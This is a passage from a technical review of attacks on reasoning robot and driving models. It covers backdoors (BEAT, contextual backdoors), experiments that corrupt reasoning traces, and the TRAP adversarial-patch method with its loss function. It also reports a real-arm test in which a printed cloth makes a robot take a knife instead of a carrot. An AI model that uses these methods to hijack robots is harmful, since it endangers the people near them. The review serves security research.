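| BEAT, Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniGibson | 77.9% | 0% | 18% |
| BEAT, Qwen2-VL-7B | ALFRED | 59.2% | 0% | 34% |
| BEAT, InternVL3-8B | OmniGibson | 74.1% | 0% | 23% |
| BEAT, InternVL3-8B | ALFRED | 80.8% | 0% | 26% |
| BEAT, GPT-4o (first stage only) | OmniGibson | 32.4% | 10.0% | 23% |
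| BEAT, GPT-4o (first stage only) | ALFRED | 55.8% | 19.5% | 14% |
| Contextual backdoor, GPT-3.5 | ProgPrompt | 82.5% | 7.5% | 16% |
| Contextual backdoor, GPT-3.5 | VoxPoser | 83.3% | 6.7% | 63.3% |

The paired views in BEAT's second stage greatly reduce false activations. Without them, InternVL3-8B activated the backdoor in 81.3% of the ALFRED scenes that contained no vase. OpenAI's training service didn't support this stage for images, which probably explains much of GPT-4o's weaker result.

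In seven of the eight rows of the table, the agent performs the attacker's task far better than the user's. This gap is weak evidence of how strongly the backdoor competes with normal behaviour, because the attacker's task is the same every time, while the user's tasks vary and these agents handle them poorly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also report a successful attack on real self-driving vehicles, but all the figures in the table come from simulators.

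### From language models to robots

The argument that these results carry over to robots has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One premise is that a robot's reasoning trace influences its movement. Reasoning VLAs are designed this way, but the formula doesn't give the size of that influence. Experiments that edit robots' traces measure it directly, and chatbot results can't substitute for them.

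The argument also depends on the attacker being able to influence the reasoning trace. A jailbreaker can do this by typing into the prompt that the model reasons from. Someone who wants a robot to take the knife usually doesn't control the instruction, so they have to use the camera, the scene state or a backdoor. The chatbot attacks don't show that any of these work. BEAT shows that backdoors work in simulation, and Huang and colleagues showed that an attack through the camera can work, using a printed pattern.

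Next, the model must treat altered reasoning as its own. The replay experiment on gpt-oss-20b is strong evidence that this can happen, but it tested only one text model. Reasoning VLAs that generate their traces and movements token by token probably behave similarly. It is less clear whether designs that pass the trace to a separate action expert do too.

Finally, an attacker who wants the robot to choose the knife has no refusal to overcome, because the user asked for a carrot and the robot agreed. H-CoT and refusal dilution both work by getting past a policy check, which a VLA trained only on recordings of movements may not have. These attacks are more relevant to planners built from chatbots, which do refuse some requests. The closest precedent for the carrot example is the finding that injected reasoning changed answers to ordinary factual questions.

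Even if all four premises hold, robots differ from chatbots in ways that could weaken the attacks. For one, a robot's trace may not be text. An attacker can't pad MolmoAct's short line or GraspVLA's box with thousands of tokens of harmless reasoning, and neither model has a justification phase to skip. The attacker can still replace the trace, and the replacement may even be easier to specify, since moving one box from the carrot to the knife changes the whole plan.

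A robot also regenerates its trace as the scene changes, so a hijack may have to survive several new traces before the gripper closes, whereas a jailbreak has to work only once. BEAT partly tests this, because its agent chooses each action afresh from the current image and a record of earlier actions. Successful attacks still lasted nine steps on average. However, the backdoor is in the model's parameters, so it is present at every step, and the record of earlier actions may help keep the malicious plan going. An attack from outside the model has neither advantage at the start.

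A jailbreak is complete once the harmful text appears, but an attack on a robot must also be physically possible, because the robot has to reach the knife, grip it and carry it. In OmniGibson, InternVL3-8B switched to the attacker's plan at almost all the right times, scoring 0.951 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false activations, but it completed the plan in only 74.1% of scenes. Zhan and colleagues found that attacks there could fail after the switch because the agent navigated badly, faced the wrong way or missed its grasp. In ALFRED, where single commands cover more of the movement, most failures came earlier, when the backdoor didn't activate because the vase was small or partly hidden. In both simulators the agent chooses from a list of ready-made actions, so neither tests whether a hijacked model could control a real arm well enough to pick up the knife.

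## Whether the written reasoning controls the movement

Getting the word "knife" into a robot's reasoning trace achieves little if the arm ignores the trace. One possibility is that the trace steers the action, so that changing the plan changes what the arm does. The alternative is that the model works out its movement directly from the image and the instruction, and the trace only restates a choice it would have made anyway. In the formula for the second step, these are two extremes:

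$$\text{steering:} \quad P_\theta(a \mid R, O, I) = P_\theta(a \mid R, O)$$

$$\text{restating:} \quad P_\theta(a \mid R, O, I) = P_\theta(a \mid O, I)$$

With pure steering, the instruction has no further effect once the trace exists, while with pure restating, the trace never affects the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter kind of steering, in which camera input can affect the action only through the trace. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would then have to produce a right turn, whatever the road looks like. A robot arm could hardly work that way, because a few sentences don't hold enough detail to guide a gripper. The practical question is how close a given model is to pure steering or pure restating.

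To find out whether the written reasoning controls the movement, researchers have to change the reasoning while keeping the image and instruction the same, or change the instruction while keeping the reasoning the same. Watching the robot isn't enough, because if it writes "pick up the carrot" and then picks up the carrot, the plan may have caused the movement, or the instruction may have caused both.

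### Four combinations of instruction and trace

Trinh and colleagues did both with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't reveal which of the ten tasks the robot should do. They corrupted a text by replacing every object name with another from a list of 29 and leaving the other words unchanged, so the robot's next step in one corrupted trace was to turn the knob on the cream cheese.

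Corrupting the instruction normally corrupts the trace too, because the model writes its trace from the instruction. The last condition therefore kept the wrong instruction but supplied the correct trace. Each condition had 600 simulated episodes. The middle columns of the table show the results expected under each extreme.

| Instruction | Trace | If the trace steers | If the trace restates | Observed success |
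|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | High | High | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | Low | High | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Low | Low | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | High | Low | 59.3% |

The reasoning trace clearly influences this model's movements but doesn't fully control them. When the instruction and the trace were both wrong, success fell from 97.3% to 11.5%, a drop of 85.8 points. Supplying the correct trace while leaving the instruction wrong raised success to 59.3%, recovering 47.8 points, or 56% of the drop. Success rose on all ten tasks, including by 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack and by 86.7 points for turning on the stove. If the trace made no difference and each task was equally likely to go up or down, all ten would rise about once in 1,024 tries.

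How much the written reasoning influences the movement depends on the instruction. The correct trace added 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong but only 20.8 when it was right, so each text partly compensates when the other is wrong. An attacker who hijacks the reasoning usually leaves the instruction intact, so 20.8 is the more relevant figure.

Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted in writing that the trace, not the instruction, would determine which object the robot handled. If so, a correct trace would recover nearly all of the loss, leaving a gap they estimated at 5 to 15 points at most. The gap was 38.0 points. They had decided in advance that a gap larger than the loss from corrupting the trace alone would falsify the hypothesis, and they reported it as falsified.

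It isn't clear what accounts for those 38 points. The wrong instruction may direct the robot towards the wrong object, or the model may perform worse when it has two contradictory texts. Trinh and colleagues suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms, which would change it without creating a contradiction.

They had also expected a wrong instruction with a correct trace to do less harm than a correct instruction with a wrong trace, but it did more, lowering performance by 38.0 points compared with 20.8. They did not test this comparison for significance because they had calculated beforehand that ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected. The comparison may also be affected by how long each corruption lasts. The wrong instruction stays the same throughout an episode, while the researchers corrupt the trace again each time the model writes one, so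 the wrong object can change partway through.

The most suggestive evidence for hijacking comes from only five episodes, in which the robot had the correct instruction to turn on the stove but its trace named something else. In three of them the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two the trace named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it and failed the task. Most of the 29 names on the list belong to objects that LIBERO-Goal lacks, so if the pattern holds, the 20.8-point drop understates what an attacker could do by naming an object in the scene.

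The experiment can't confirm this, because LIBERO scores only the original goal. The study also covers only one model and ten tasks, all in simulation. The swaps were random, whereas an attacker would choose the most effective ones. Each task had at most three different corrupted instructions, and some of these may have kept the original meaning, since the list includes both "bowl" and "black bowl".

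### Which parts of the trace matter

The March 2026 version of the same paper compared seven ways of corrupting DeepThinkVLA's trace, with the image and instruction intact, across all four LIBERO suites.

| Corruption of the trace | Effect on task success |
|---|---|
| Swapping object names | −8.3 points on average, −19.3 on LIBERO-Goal |
| Shuffling the sentences | within 2 points in every suite |
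| Reversing directions (left and right, open and close) | within 2.5 points in every suite |
| Padding with filler | within 2 points in every suite |
| Replacing half the tokens at random | within 1 point on average, −4.4 on LIBERO-Goal |
| Replacing a rising share of tokens at random | −5.3 points on average at 100%, −16.5 on LIBERO-Goal |
| Having a language model write a plausible but wrong plan | −0.5 points on average |

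The 19.3-point drop on LIBERO-Goal became 20.8 points when the researchers reran the condition in a rebuilt software environment. Only the object names seem to matter much. Replacing every token at random also hurts performance, but that replaces the object names too. When the robot succeeded on LIBERO-Goal despite swapped names, it took 159 steps on average instead of 117.

The padding result is hard to interpret because the two versions of the paper describe it differently. In the March version, filler replaces the whole trace, which would mean that DeepThinkVLA can do without a meaningful trace and that wrong object names hurt its performance by misleading it. In the October version, filler is added to a trace that keeps its object names, which would show only that extra text is harmless.

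The plausible wrong plans are stronger evidence against the view that hijacking is easy. A large language model rewrote each trace so that it named the wrong target and reversed the directions but still read sensibly. This is close to what an attacker would want, yet success barely fell. Trinh and colleagues explain that the rewritten traces still mentioned many objects that were really in the scene, whereas the mechanical swap removed all of them. That explains why the robot was not confused, but not why it didn't go to the wrong target. If the rewrites did change the target, the robot usually followed its instruction rather than the trace, which fits poorly with the two cream cheese episodes.

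### When the trace and the instruction name different tasks

Huang and colleagues tested three other models before designing their printed pattern. In the masking test, the model wrote its trace normally, then chose its movement with the instruction hidden. In the shuffling test, it wrote a trace for one task, then received the instruction for another. They repeated the intervention at every step of an episode and counted how often the robot completed each task.

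| Model | Form of the trace | Normal success | Instruction hidden | Conflict: trace's task | Conflict: instruction's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | Box and grasp pose | 94.20% | 92.60% | 94.20% | 0.00% |
| InstructVLA | Subtasks in words | 45.23% | 39.95% | 16.42% | 13.43% |
| MolmoAct | Depth and a drawn line | 50.40% | 17.35% | 12.94% | 16.26% |

GraspVLA's written reasoning almost entirely controlled its movement. When the trace conflicted with the instruction, the robot followed the trace 94.2% of the time, the same as its normal success rate, and never completed the instructed task. All of its test tasks were to pick something up, so a box around an object specifies the whole goal.

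InstructVLA kept 88% of its normal success with the instruction hidden, which shows that its written subtask can nearly replace the instruction. But when the two conflicted, the subtask had hardly more influence than the instruction. MolmoAct lost about two thirds of its success when it had only its trace, a line across the image, and when the trace and instruction conflicted, the instruction had slightly more influence. The line shows where the gripper should go but doesn't name the object or the action, which may be why it wasn't enough on its own.

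Both models completed neither task in about 70% of conflicts. They fail about half the time even without a conflict, so these rates are a blunt measure. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared the shape of each movement with the model's normal movements for the two tasks:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{sim}(T, T_R) - \text{sim}(T, T_I)}{\text{sim}(T, T_R) + \text{sim}(T, T_I)}$$

$T$ is the path the robot took, $T_R$ its normal path for the trace's task and $T_I$ its normal path for the instruction's task. The function sim measures the similarity of two paths, from 0 to 1. A score above zero means the robot followed the trace more than the instruction. GraspVLA averaged 0.53. InstructVLA and MolmoAct both averaged 0.05, with scores spread fairly evenly on either side of zero, so neither the trace nor the instruction reliably determined how they moved. Huang and colleagues describe the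 instruction and the trace as competitors.

### What correct reasoning adds

In an early test of embodied chain-of-thought by Zawalski and colleagues, human corrections to the robot's reasoning traces raised its success rate from 32% to 80%, according to Trinh and colleagues. These corrections moved the traces towards the instruction, so the result shows that people can steer a robot back to its task through its traces, but not that an attacker can steer it away. The benefit also does not extend to every model. Karnik and colleagues found that correcting DeepThinkVLA's traces barely changed its task success.

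One explanation is that reasoning helps robots mainly during training. According to Huang and colleagues, ECoT-Lite, a 2025 study of training strategies for embodied reasoning, attributes most of the gain to better internal representations. A model trained to describe where a carrot is may locate the carrot better, even if it no longer writes the description when it acts.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that chooses its action before writing its reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect the choice. They trained OpenVLA both this way and in the usual order on LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks. The success rate was 67.1% when the reasoning came first and 69.2% when it came afterwards. Without any reasoning it was 62.0%, but that figure comes from another group's work and may reflect other differences.

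The two OpenVLA versions also differed in their training, so the order at the moment of acting may not be what separated them. A driving model that Lin and colleagues trained on an equal mix of both orders gives a fairer comparison, because its parameters are the same either way. It scored 74.0% on navigation decisions when it decided first and 71.7% when it reasoned first. (These scores are F1, which combines missed and mistaken decisions, with 100% being perfect.)

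The benefit of reasoning first also shrank as the underlying driving model improved. At an early stage of training, reasoning raised the navigation score from 63.7% to 68.9%. At the last stage it lowered the score from 73.5% to 72.1%, though more concise and better organised reasoning raised it to 73.9%. Builders of capable robots may therefore lose little performance by having them act first and explain afterwards. Attackers would then be unable to change the current movement by altering the written reasoning, but people would also be unable to read the plan before the robot moves.

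### What a car's explanation reveals about its path

In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a car's movement can be predicted from the written rationale in ordinary driving scenes. They had a separate language model predict, using only the text that NVIDIA's Alpamayo had written, whether the planned path would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. The predictions were right for 84.3% of 1,181 clips, but only 24.5% of the plans ended in a stop, so always guessing that the car would keep moving would have been right 75.5% of the time.

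The rationales are too general to determine the path. The 1,181 clips share 258 distinct rationales, and 36.9% of the clips have a rationale that also appears in clips with the opposite stopping outcome. The most common rationale, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appears in 245 clips, whose planned driving distances range from about 10 to 208 metres. The text therefore omits much of the decision about how far and how fast to drive.

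A rationale can also predict a movement without causing it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's path ended on the side, left or right, given in its reasoning. AutoVLA, a driving model that writes its path as tokens after its reasoning, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. The check may undercount matches for the Alpamayo models because they often describe small nudges within a lane, and a nudge to the left on a road that curves right could end up on the right.

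Manalu and colleagues then edited the reasoning and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a)$$

$D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths, and $a$ is the path the model produced with its own reasoning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras completely. All figures in the table are in metres.

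| Model and dataset | Delete the reasoning | Rewrite the decision | Negate the decision | Borrow another scene's decision | Blank the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
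| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's text describes its turns well, but deleting the text affects the path more than reversing its meaning does. Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction predicts its path poorly, yet it is the only model that responds strongly to all three changes of content. Monitoring a model by reading its traces works only if they predict the movement, while attacking it by editing them works only if they cause the movement, and a model can have one property without the other.

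Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because no change to the content of the reasoning moved the path more than 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. But that is an extreme comparison. Rewriting the decision moved the last point of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. If even half of that were sideways, it could matter on a narrow road.

Training studies also find a loose connection between written reasoning and movement. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing written reasoning barely changed driving scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. It concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of training. Manalu and colleagues point out that the study compared models trained with and without the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a model that has learned to reason depends on what it writes.

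Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's performance on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good paths. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so the model had learned to drive better in ways that did not depend on its explanations.

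### Why the answers differ

Reversing "left" and "right" in DeepThinkVLA's traces did almost nothing, but when Lin and colleagues reversed the direction words in their driving model's reasoning, its navigation score fell from 72.1% to 16.8%. A fixed trace that didn't match the scene cut the score to 11.8%. The results differ because the driving model had to output a direction that its reasoning had already stated, so it could copy it. On a tabletop, "left" describes the position of the bowl, which the robot can already see.

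The same driving model also shows how much depends on the output. For a second task, it had to draw a path to a target instead of giving a command. The mismatched trace raised its average path error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Lin and colleagues measured the trace's contribution as

$$c_R = \log P_\theta(a^* \mid R, O, I) - \log P_\theta(a^* \mid \tilde{R}, O, I)$$

where $a^*$ is the correct output and $\tilde{R}$ is filler of the same length as the trace. The average was 1.81 for navigation commands and 0.09 for paths. A corresponding measure for the image, comparing the real view with a black frame, was 0.25 for commands and 0.48 for paths. Where the answer was geometric, the model relied more on what it saw.

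Trinh and colleagues' results follow a similar pattern across the LIBERO suites. The table shows how many percentage points DeepThinkVLA's success rate fell in the March tests when the researchers swapped object names.

| Suite | Names swapped in the trace | Names swapped in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 19.3 | 85.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.2 | 36.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 4.7 | 32.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 3.2 | 22.3 |

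Both kinds of corruption do by far the most damage in LIBERO-Goal, the only suite where the image gives no clue to the goal. The figure for LIBERO-Object is low partly because the swap never changed the destination, which is the same basket for every object.

The model's design makes a large difference even when the goal is left open. GraspVLA's action expert uses the box and grasp pose as its target. Manalu and colleagues note that ORION's planner works from an internal planning signal, not the emitted text, which may explain why telling it to do the opposite had no measurable effect. Training also matters. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, but of the versions Manalu and colleagues tested, only 1.5 had gone through reinforcement learning, and it was much more sensitive to edited decisions. That sensitivity doesn't conflict with Foutter and colleagues' findings, since a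 model can respond to a false explanation without having learned to write good ones.

The carrot and knife example is close to the best case for an attacker. Both objects are in view and the robot can pick up either, so the image doesn't determine which one to take. GraspVLA's trace is a box, and the robot moves to wherever that box is. DeepThinkVLA would probably be harder to redirect through its trace alone, since it still completed about three quarters of its tasks on LIBERO-Goal when every object name in the trace was wrong.

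## Image patterns that change the robot's reasoning

An attacker usually can't edit a robot's reasoning trace, but might be able to leave a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, where the robot's camera will see it. To a person, the patch can look like an ordinary picture or tablecloth. Because the model generates its trace from the camera image, the patch can make it plan to pick up a knife even though the instruction is still "pick up the carrot".

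Huang and colleagues call their version of this attack TRAP. Their attacker has the model's parameters and can put one pattern in the scene, but can't change the user's instruction. The attacker knows which objects will be on the table, but not where.

### What the pattern has to achieve

The attack searches for the pattern, $\delta$, that keeps the sum of four penalties as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} + w_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + w_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}\right]$$

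$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many camera images, and each $w$ sets the weight of a penalty. The trace penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t}, \tilde{O}, I)$$

where $r^*$ is the trace the attacker wants and $\tilde{O}$ is the camera image with the pattern in it. $P_\theta$ is the same next-token probability that the model uses to generate any trace, and $I$ is still the user's real instruction. The penalty shrinks as the attacker's trace becomes more probable, so a good pattern makes an honest instruction lead to the wrong plan.

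The action penalty measures how far the robot's movement is from the one the attacker wants. The content penalty keeps the pattern close to an ordinary picture, and the smoothness penalty discourages speckle, which would look odd on a table. Huang and colleagues left out the last two penalties in simulation, so their simulated success rates are for patterns with no constraint on their appearance.

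The attack targeted only the part of each model's trace that carries the goal: the box in GraspVLA, the line on the image in MolmoAct, and the subtask in words in InstructVLA. The attacker's desired trace is one the same model produces when a user asks for the other object, so a hijacked trace may look normal except that it doesn't match the instruction.

The pattern also has to keep working throughout a movement, because GraspVLA generates about five traces a second. If the next trace puts the box on the carrot, the arm may turn back. The camera image changes too as the arm moves through it. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the penalties over images from complete movements, with the objects in many different positions.

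In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less information. The attacker sees only the first 40 steps of a movement that can last from 220 to 520 steps, depending on the LIBERO suite, and must then fix the pattern for the rest. OpenVLA, which generates no reasoning trace, still failed in 72% to 90% of episodes. A fixed pattern can therefore keep working on images that the attacker never saw. However, Wang and colleagues count any failed task as a success for the attacker, and one stretch of wrong actions is enough to make a task fail, so these rates don't measure how consistently the pattern works during an episode.

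### Results in simulation

In each of the main tests, the user asked for one task, such as picking up an orange, and the attacker wanted another, such as picking up a can of cola. Huang and colleagues computed one pattern per task from 25 arrangements of the objects and also tried it on 10 new arrangements. They compared it with random noise, a pattern aimed only at the movement, and one aimed only at the trace. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

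| Pattern | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97% | 3.39% | 0.32% | 1.56% |
| Aimed at the action only | 9.68% | 6.77% | 0.00% | 5.48% |
| Aimed at the trace only | 49.52% | 4.03% | 69.04% | 40.86% |
| Aimed at both (TRAP) | 48.06% | 33.71% | 75.84% | 52.54% |
| TRAP, new arrangements | 48.00% | 31.60% | 75.20% | 51.60% |

MolmoAct and InstructVLA complete only about half of their tasks without an attack, so their figures understate how well the patterns steer them. For example, MolmoAct did what the attacker wanted about as often as it normally does what a user wants.

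GraspVLA's result is easy to explain because its arm goes wherever the box is, but MolmoAct's is more puzzling. In the earlier test with conflicting instructions, MolmoAct completed the trace's task only 12.94% of the time, yet a pattern aimed only at the trace succeeded 49.52% of the time. The two tests used different sets of tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the pattern doesn't work through the trace alone. The pattern is still in the image when the model chooses its movement, whereas the earlier test used clean images. Huang and colleagues also found that the pattern shifted MolmoAct's attention from the orange to the can while it generated its trace. Its attention may have shifted in the same way when it chose its movement.

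InstructVLA generated the attacker's subtask, but its movements then broke down, and it often repeated the same one. Its internal activations had moved far from their normal range. Adding the action penalty kept them closer to normal and raised the success rate from 4.03% to 33.71%. This fits the earlier finding that InstructVLA's written subtask only weakly influences its movements.

Action-only patterns can still be harmful, despite the 5.48% result. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses natural-looking patterns to attack the movements of two models without reasoning, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and reports success rates of 79.3% to 100%. The lower rates are for an attacker who can see only the model's output movements. In the same tests, an older action-only method, of the kind Huang and colleagues used for comparison, reached 99.8% on OpenVLA.

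Most of this difference probably comes from what each group counts. Han and colleagues try to force a fixed movement, such as stalling the arm, and they list a 23.5% attack success rate for scenes with no pattern. That is almost exactly OpenVLA's normal failure rate, so they seem to be counting failed tasks. Making a robot complete a different task is much harder than making it fail at its own. No experiment here tests the same targeted pattern on one model with and without its reasoning trace, which would show directly whether reasoning makes a robot easier to steer.

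### What weakens the attack

The attacker needs to guess roughly what the user will say. On the task where the attack worked best, rephrasing the instruction lowered its success rate only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct, but from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, which reasons in words. Huang and colleagues also tried to make one pattern work for several requests. When the requests concerned objects in the scene, the pattern succeeded 0.7% of the time on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. It succeeded more often when the requests had nothing to do with the scene, probably because the instruction then competed less with the pattern.

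Covering part of the pattern also weakens the attack. When a tenth of the pattern's area was hidden at the centre, the attack's success rate in simulation fell to 2.8% for MolmoAct, 20.0% for InstructVLA and zero for GraspVLA. Hiding the same area at the edge reduced the success rate less.

An attacker without the robot's exact model can compute a pattern on a related model and hope it also works on the robot's. This is realistic because many builders privately fine-tune a public model. Huang and colleagues tested patterns made for one version of a model on another version of it. The attack's success rate fell from 48.05% to 18.39% for MolmoAct and from 33.10% to 9.20% for InstructVLA. On the second version of InstructVLA, the robot's path was on average closer to the user's task than to the attacker's.

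Patterns that only cause failure seem to carry over better to other models. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, report that their pattern raised the average failure rate of π0, whose design differs from OpenVLA's, from about 14% to 63%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) may help explain why. It compares a model's internal representation of the scene with and without a patch that causes wrong movements. Most of the representation stays the same, but at the patch's location it contains strong robot-like features. Every fine-tuned version of a model still has to recognise the robot's arm, so a false arm could plausibly confuse all of them. A pattern that turns "carrot" into "knife" depends on finer details, which fine-tuning is more likely to disturb.

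### The carrot and the knife on a real arm

For the carrot-and-knife test, Huang and colleagues ran GraspVLA on a Franka arm with two cameras. In the first version, the printed pattern lay flat and uncovered on the table. The pattern took control of at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials. In 5 of the 15, it controlled the reasoning throughout, and the robot picked up the knife.

Capturing one step is a weak test of success, because at five traces a second, each trace controls the arm for only about a fifth of a second. The 5 complete hijacks matter more, but with only 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 15% to 58%. The hijacks are unlikely to be due to chance, because random noise made GraspVLA complete the attacker's task only 0.32% of the time in simulation.

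The second version was a larger print used as a tablecloth, partly hidden by the objects standing on it. One cloth succeeded in 19 of 50 trials (38%). Another, made to look more like a normal picture, succeeded in 17 of 50 (34%). A difference of two trials is too small to mean much, so making the cloth less conspicuous seems to have had little effect on its success rate. The researchers also show the cloth working after they rearranged the objects or changed the lighting, and a second case in which a robot told to pick up a computer mouse takes the scissors. They give no success rates for these.

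Huang and colleagues traced the failures to two main causes. Large arm movements changed the camera image so much that it no longer resembled the images used to compute the pattern. In other trials, GraspVLA put its box around the pattern itself, perhaps because the pattern had picked up some of the knife's green texture. Some randomness in how GraspVLA generates its movements also makes it harder to control from start to finish.

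In the physical test, the attacker had a lot of information, including the parameters of the exact model on the robot and how that room's camera would capture the print. The researchers used only simulation to test patterns transferred from a related model. An attacker with a printed cloth and no knowledge of the robot would probably do much worse than 34%.

### Whether reasoning makes a robot sturdier

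In their summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues say that making a robot's reasoning visible does not automatically make it safe. Some builders also hope that a robot that reasons first will cope better with a bad image. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) reports that explicit spatial reasoning helped its VLA handle changes of viewpoint, lighting and starting position. But developers usually compare whole systems, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the reasoning.

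*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, July 2026) compares three models on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, does not reason. DeepThinkVLA writes out its reasoning. RD-VLA reasons without producing text, by passing its internal activations through the same layers 12 times before it acts.

The researchers first added random noise to the camera images. They then ran white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters to find the most damaging change that alters each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. A one-step attack calculates the change once, and a ten-step attack refines it repeatedly. These changes cover the whole image, so an attacker could not print them on a card. The tests measure how sensitive a model is to such changes, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a patch. Each figure is the task success rate over 600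 simulated episodes.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning) | DeepThinkVLA (written) | RD-VLA (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Image noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| White-box, one step | 83.5% | 55.8% | not tested |
| White-box, ten steps, half strength | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| White-box, ten steps | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA is clearly the most fragile of the three models. DeepThinkVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are harder to rank. Their difference under noise is small enough to be chance (p = 0.30). DeepThinkVLA did much better than OpenVLA-OFT against the ten-step attack but much worse against the one-step attack, so its advantage depends on how the attacker calculates the change to the image. Neither model was consistently better on LIBERO-Plus, which tests more ordinary disturbances. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 76.2% of episodes with a moved camera,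 compared with 57.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, but in 90.0% with changed lighting, compared with 97.5% for OpenVLA-OFT.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning was protecting DeepThinkVLA from noise by running the model with an empty trace. Success under noise was 91.2%, compared with 92.7% with the trace, which was not a significant difference. Further analysis put any benefit from the trace below five percentage points. An empty trace is an unusual input for a model that has learned to reason, so it could have distorted the result slightly. The test covered only noise, so the trace might still account for some of DeepThinkVLA's advantage against the ten-step attack.

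#### Testing the depth of the hidden reasoning

An obvious explanation for RD-VLA's collapse is that each pass through the layers magnifies the disturbance a little more. Under noise, RD-VLA magnified disturbances 8.22 times as much as OpenVLA-OFT. If 12 passes contributed equally, each would multiply the disturbance by about 1.192, since $1.192^{12} \approx 8.2$. Trinh and colleagues tested this by changing the number of passes, $K$, and measuring

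$$\rho(K) = \frac{\text{average change in the movement}}{\text{size of the change to the image}}$$

under the ten-step attack. Going from 8 passes to 12 should have doubled $\rho$, because $1.192^4 \approx 2.0$. Instead it went from 48.70 to 48.96, a ratio of 1.005. They conclude that the depth of the reasoning is not the cause, and that the weakness comes from the image encoder and the state in which the repeated passes settle.

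Another measurement makes this less conclusive. Doubling the strength of the attack, from 4 levels to 8, changed the average movement error by less than 2%. The error may already have been as large as it could get, in which case extra passes could not have increased it, whatever they did to the disturbance. Repeating the test with weaker disturbances would show whether this was the case. Either way, shortening the reasoning gives no protection, since the robot's success rate under attack was 0% with 4, 8 or 12 passes.

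The larger limitation is that the study tested only one model of each type. RD-VLA is also by far the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters against about 3 billion for DeepThinkVLA and 7 billion for OpenVLA-OFT, and the three differ in training and in how they generate movements. RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT use vision-language models from the same family, so that component is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. The researchers tried to add a second model with written reasoning, but it completed none of its trial tasks after retraining. Results from these three models can't show that hidden reasoning is fragile in general.

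#### A driving model in fog and darkness

Evidence from driving is more favourable to reasoning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenes with added noise, fog, darkness or glare, both with its full explanation and with the explanation cut to a single token. Average path error was 11.8% lower when the model wrote its full explanation, and the advantage appeared in every condition. Both runs used the same model, so size and training can't explain the difference. The result shows that the model drives better with its explanation, but not that the explanation limits the damage done by a bad image.

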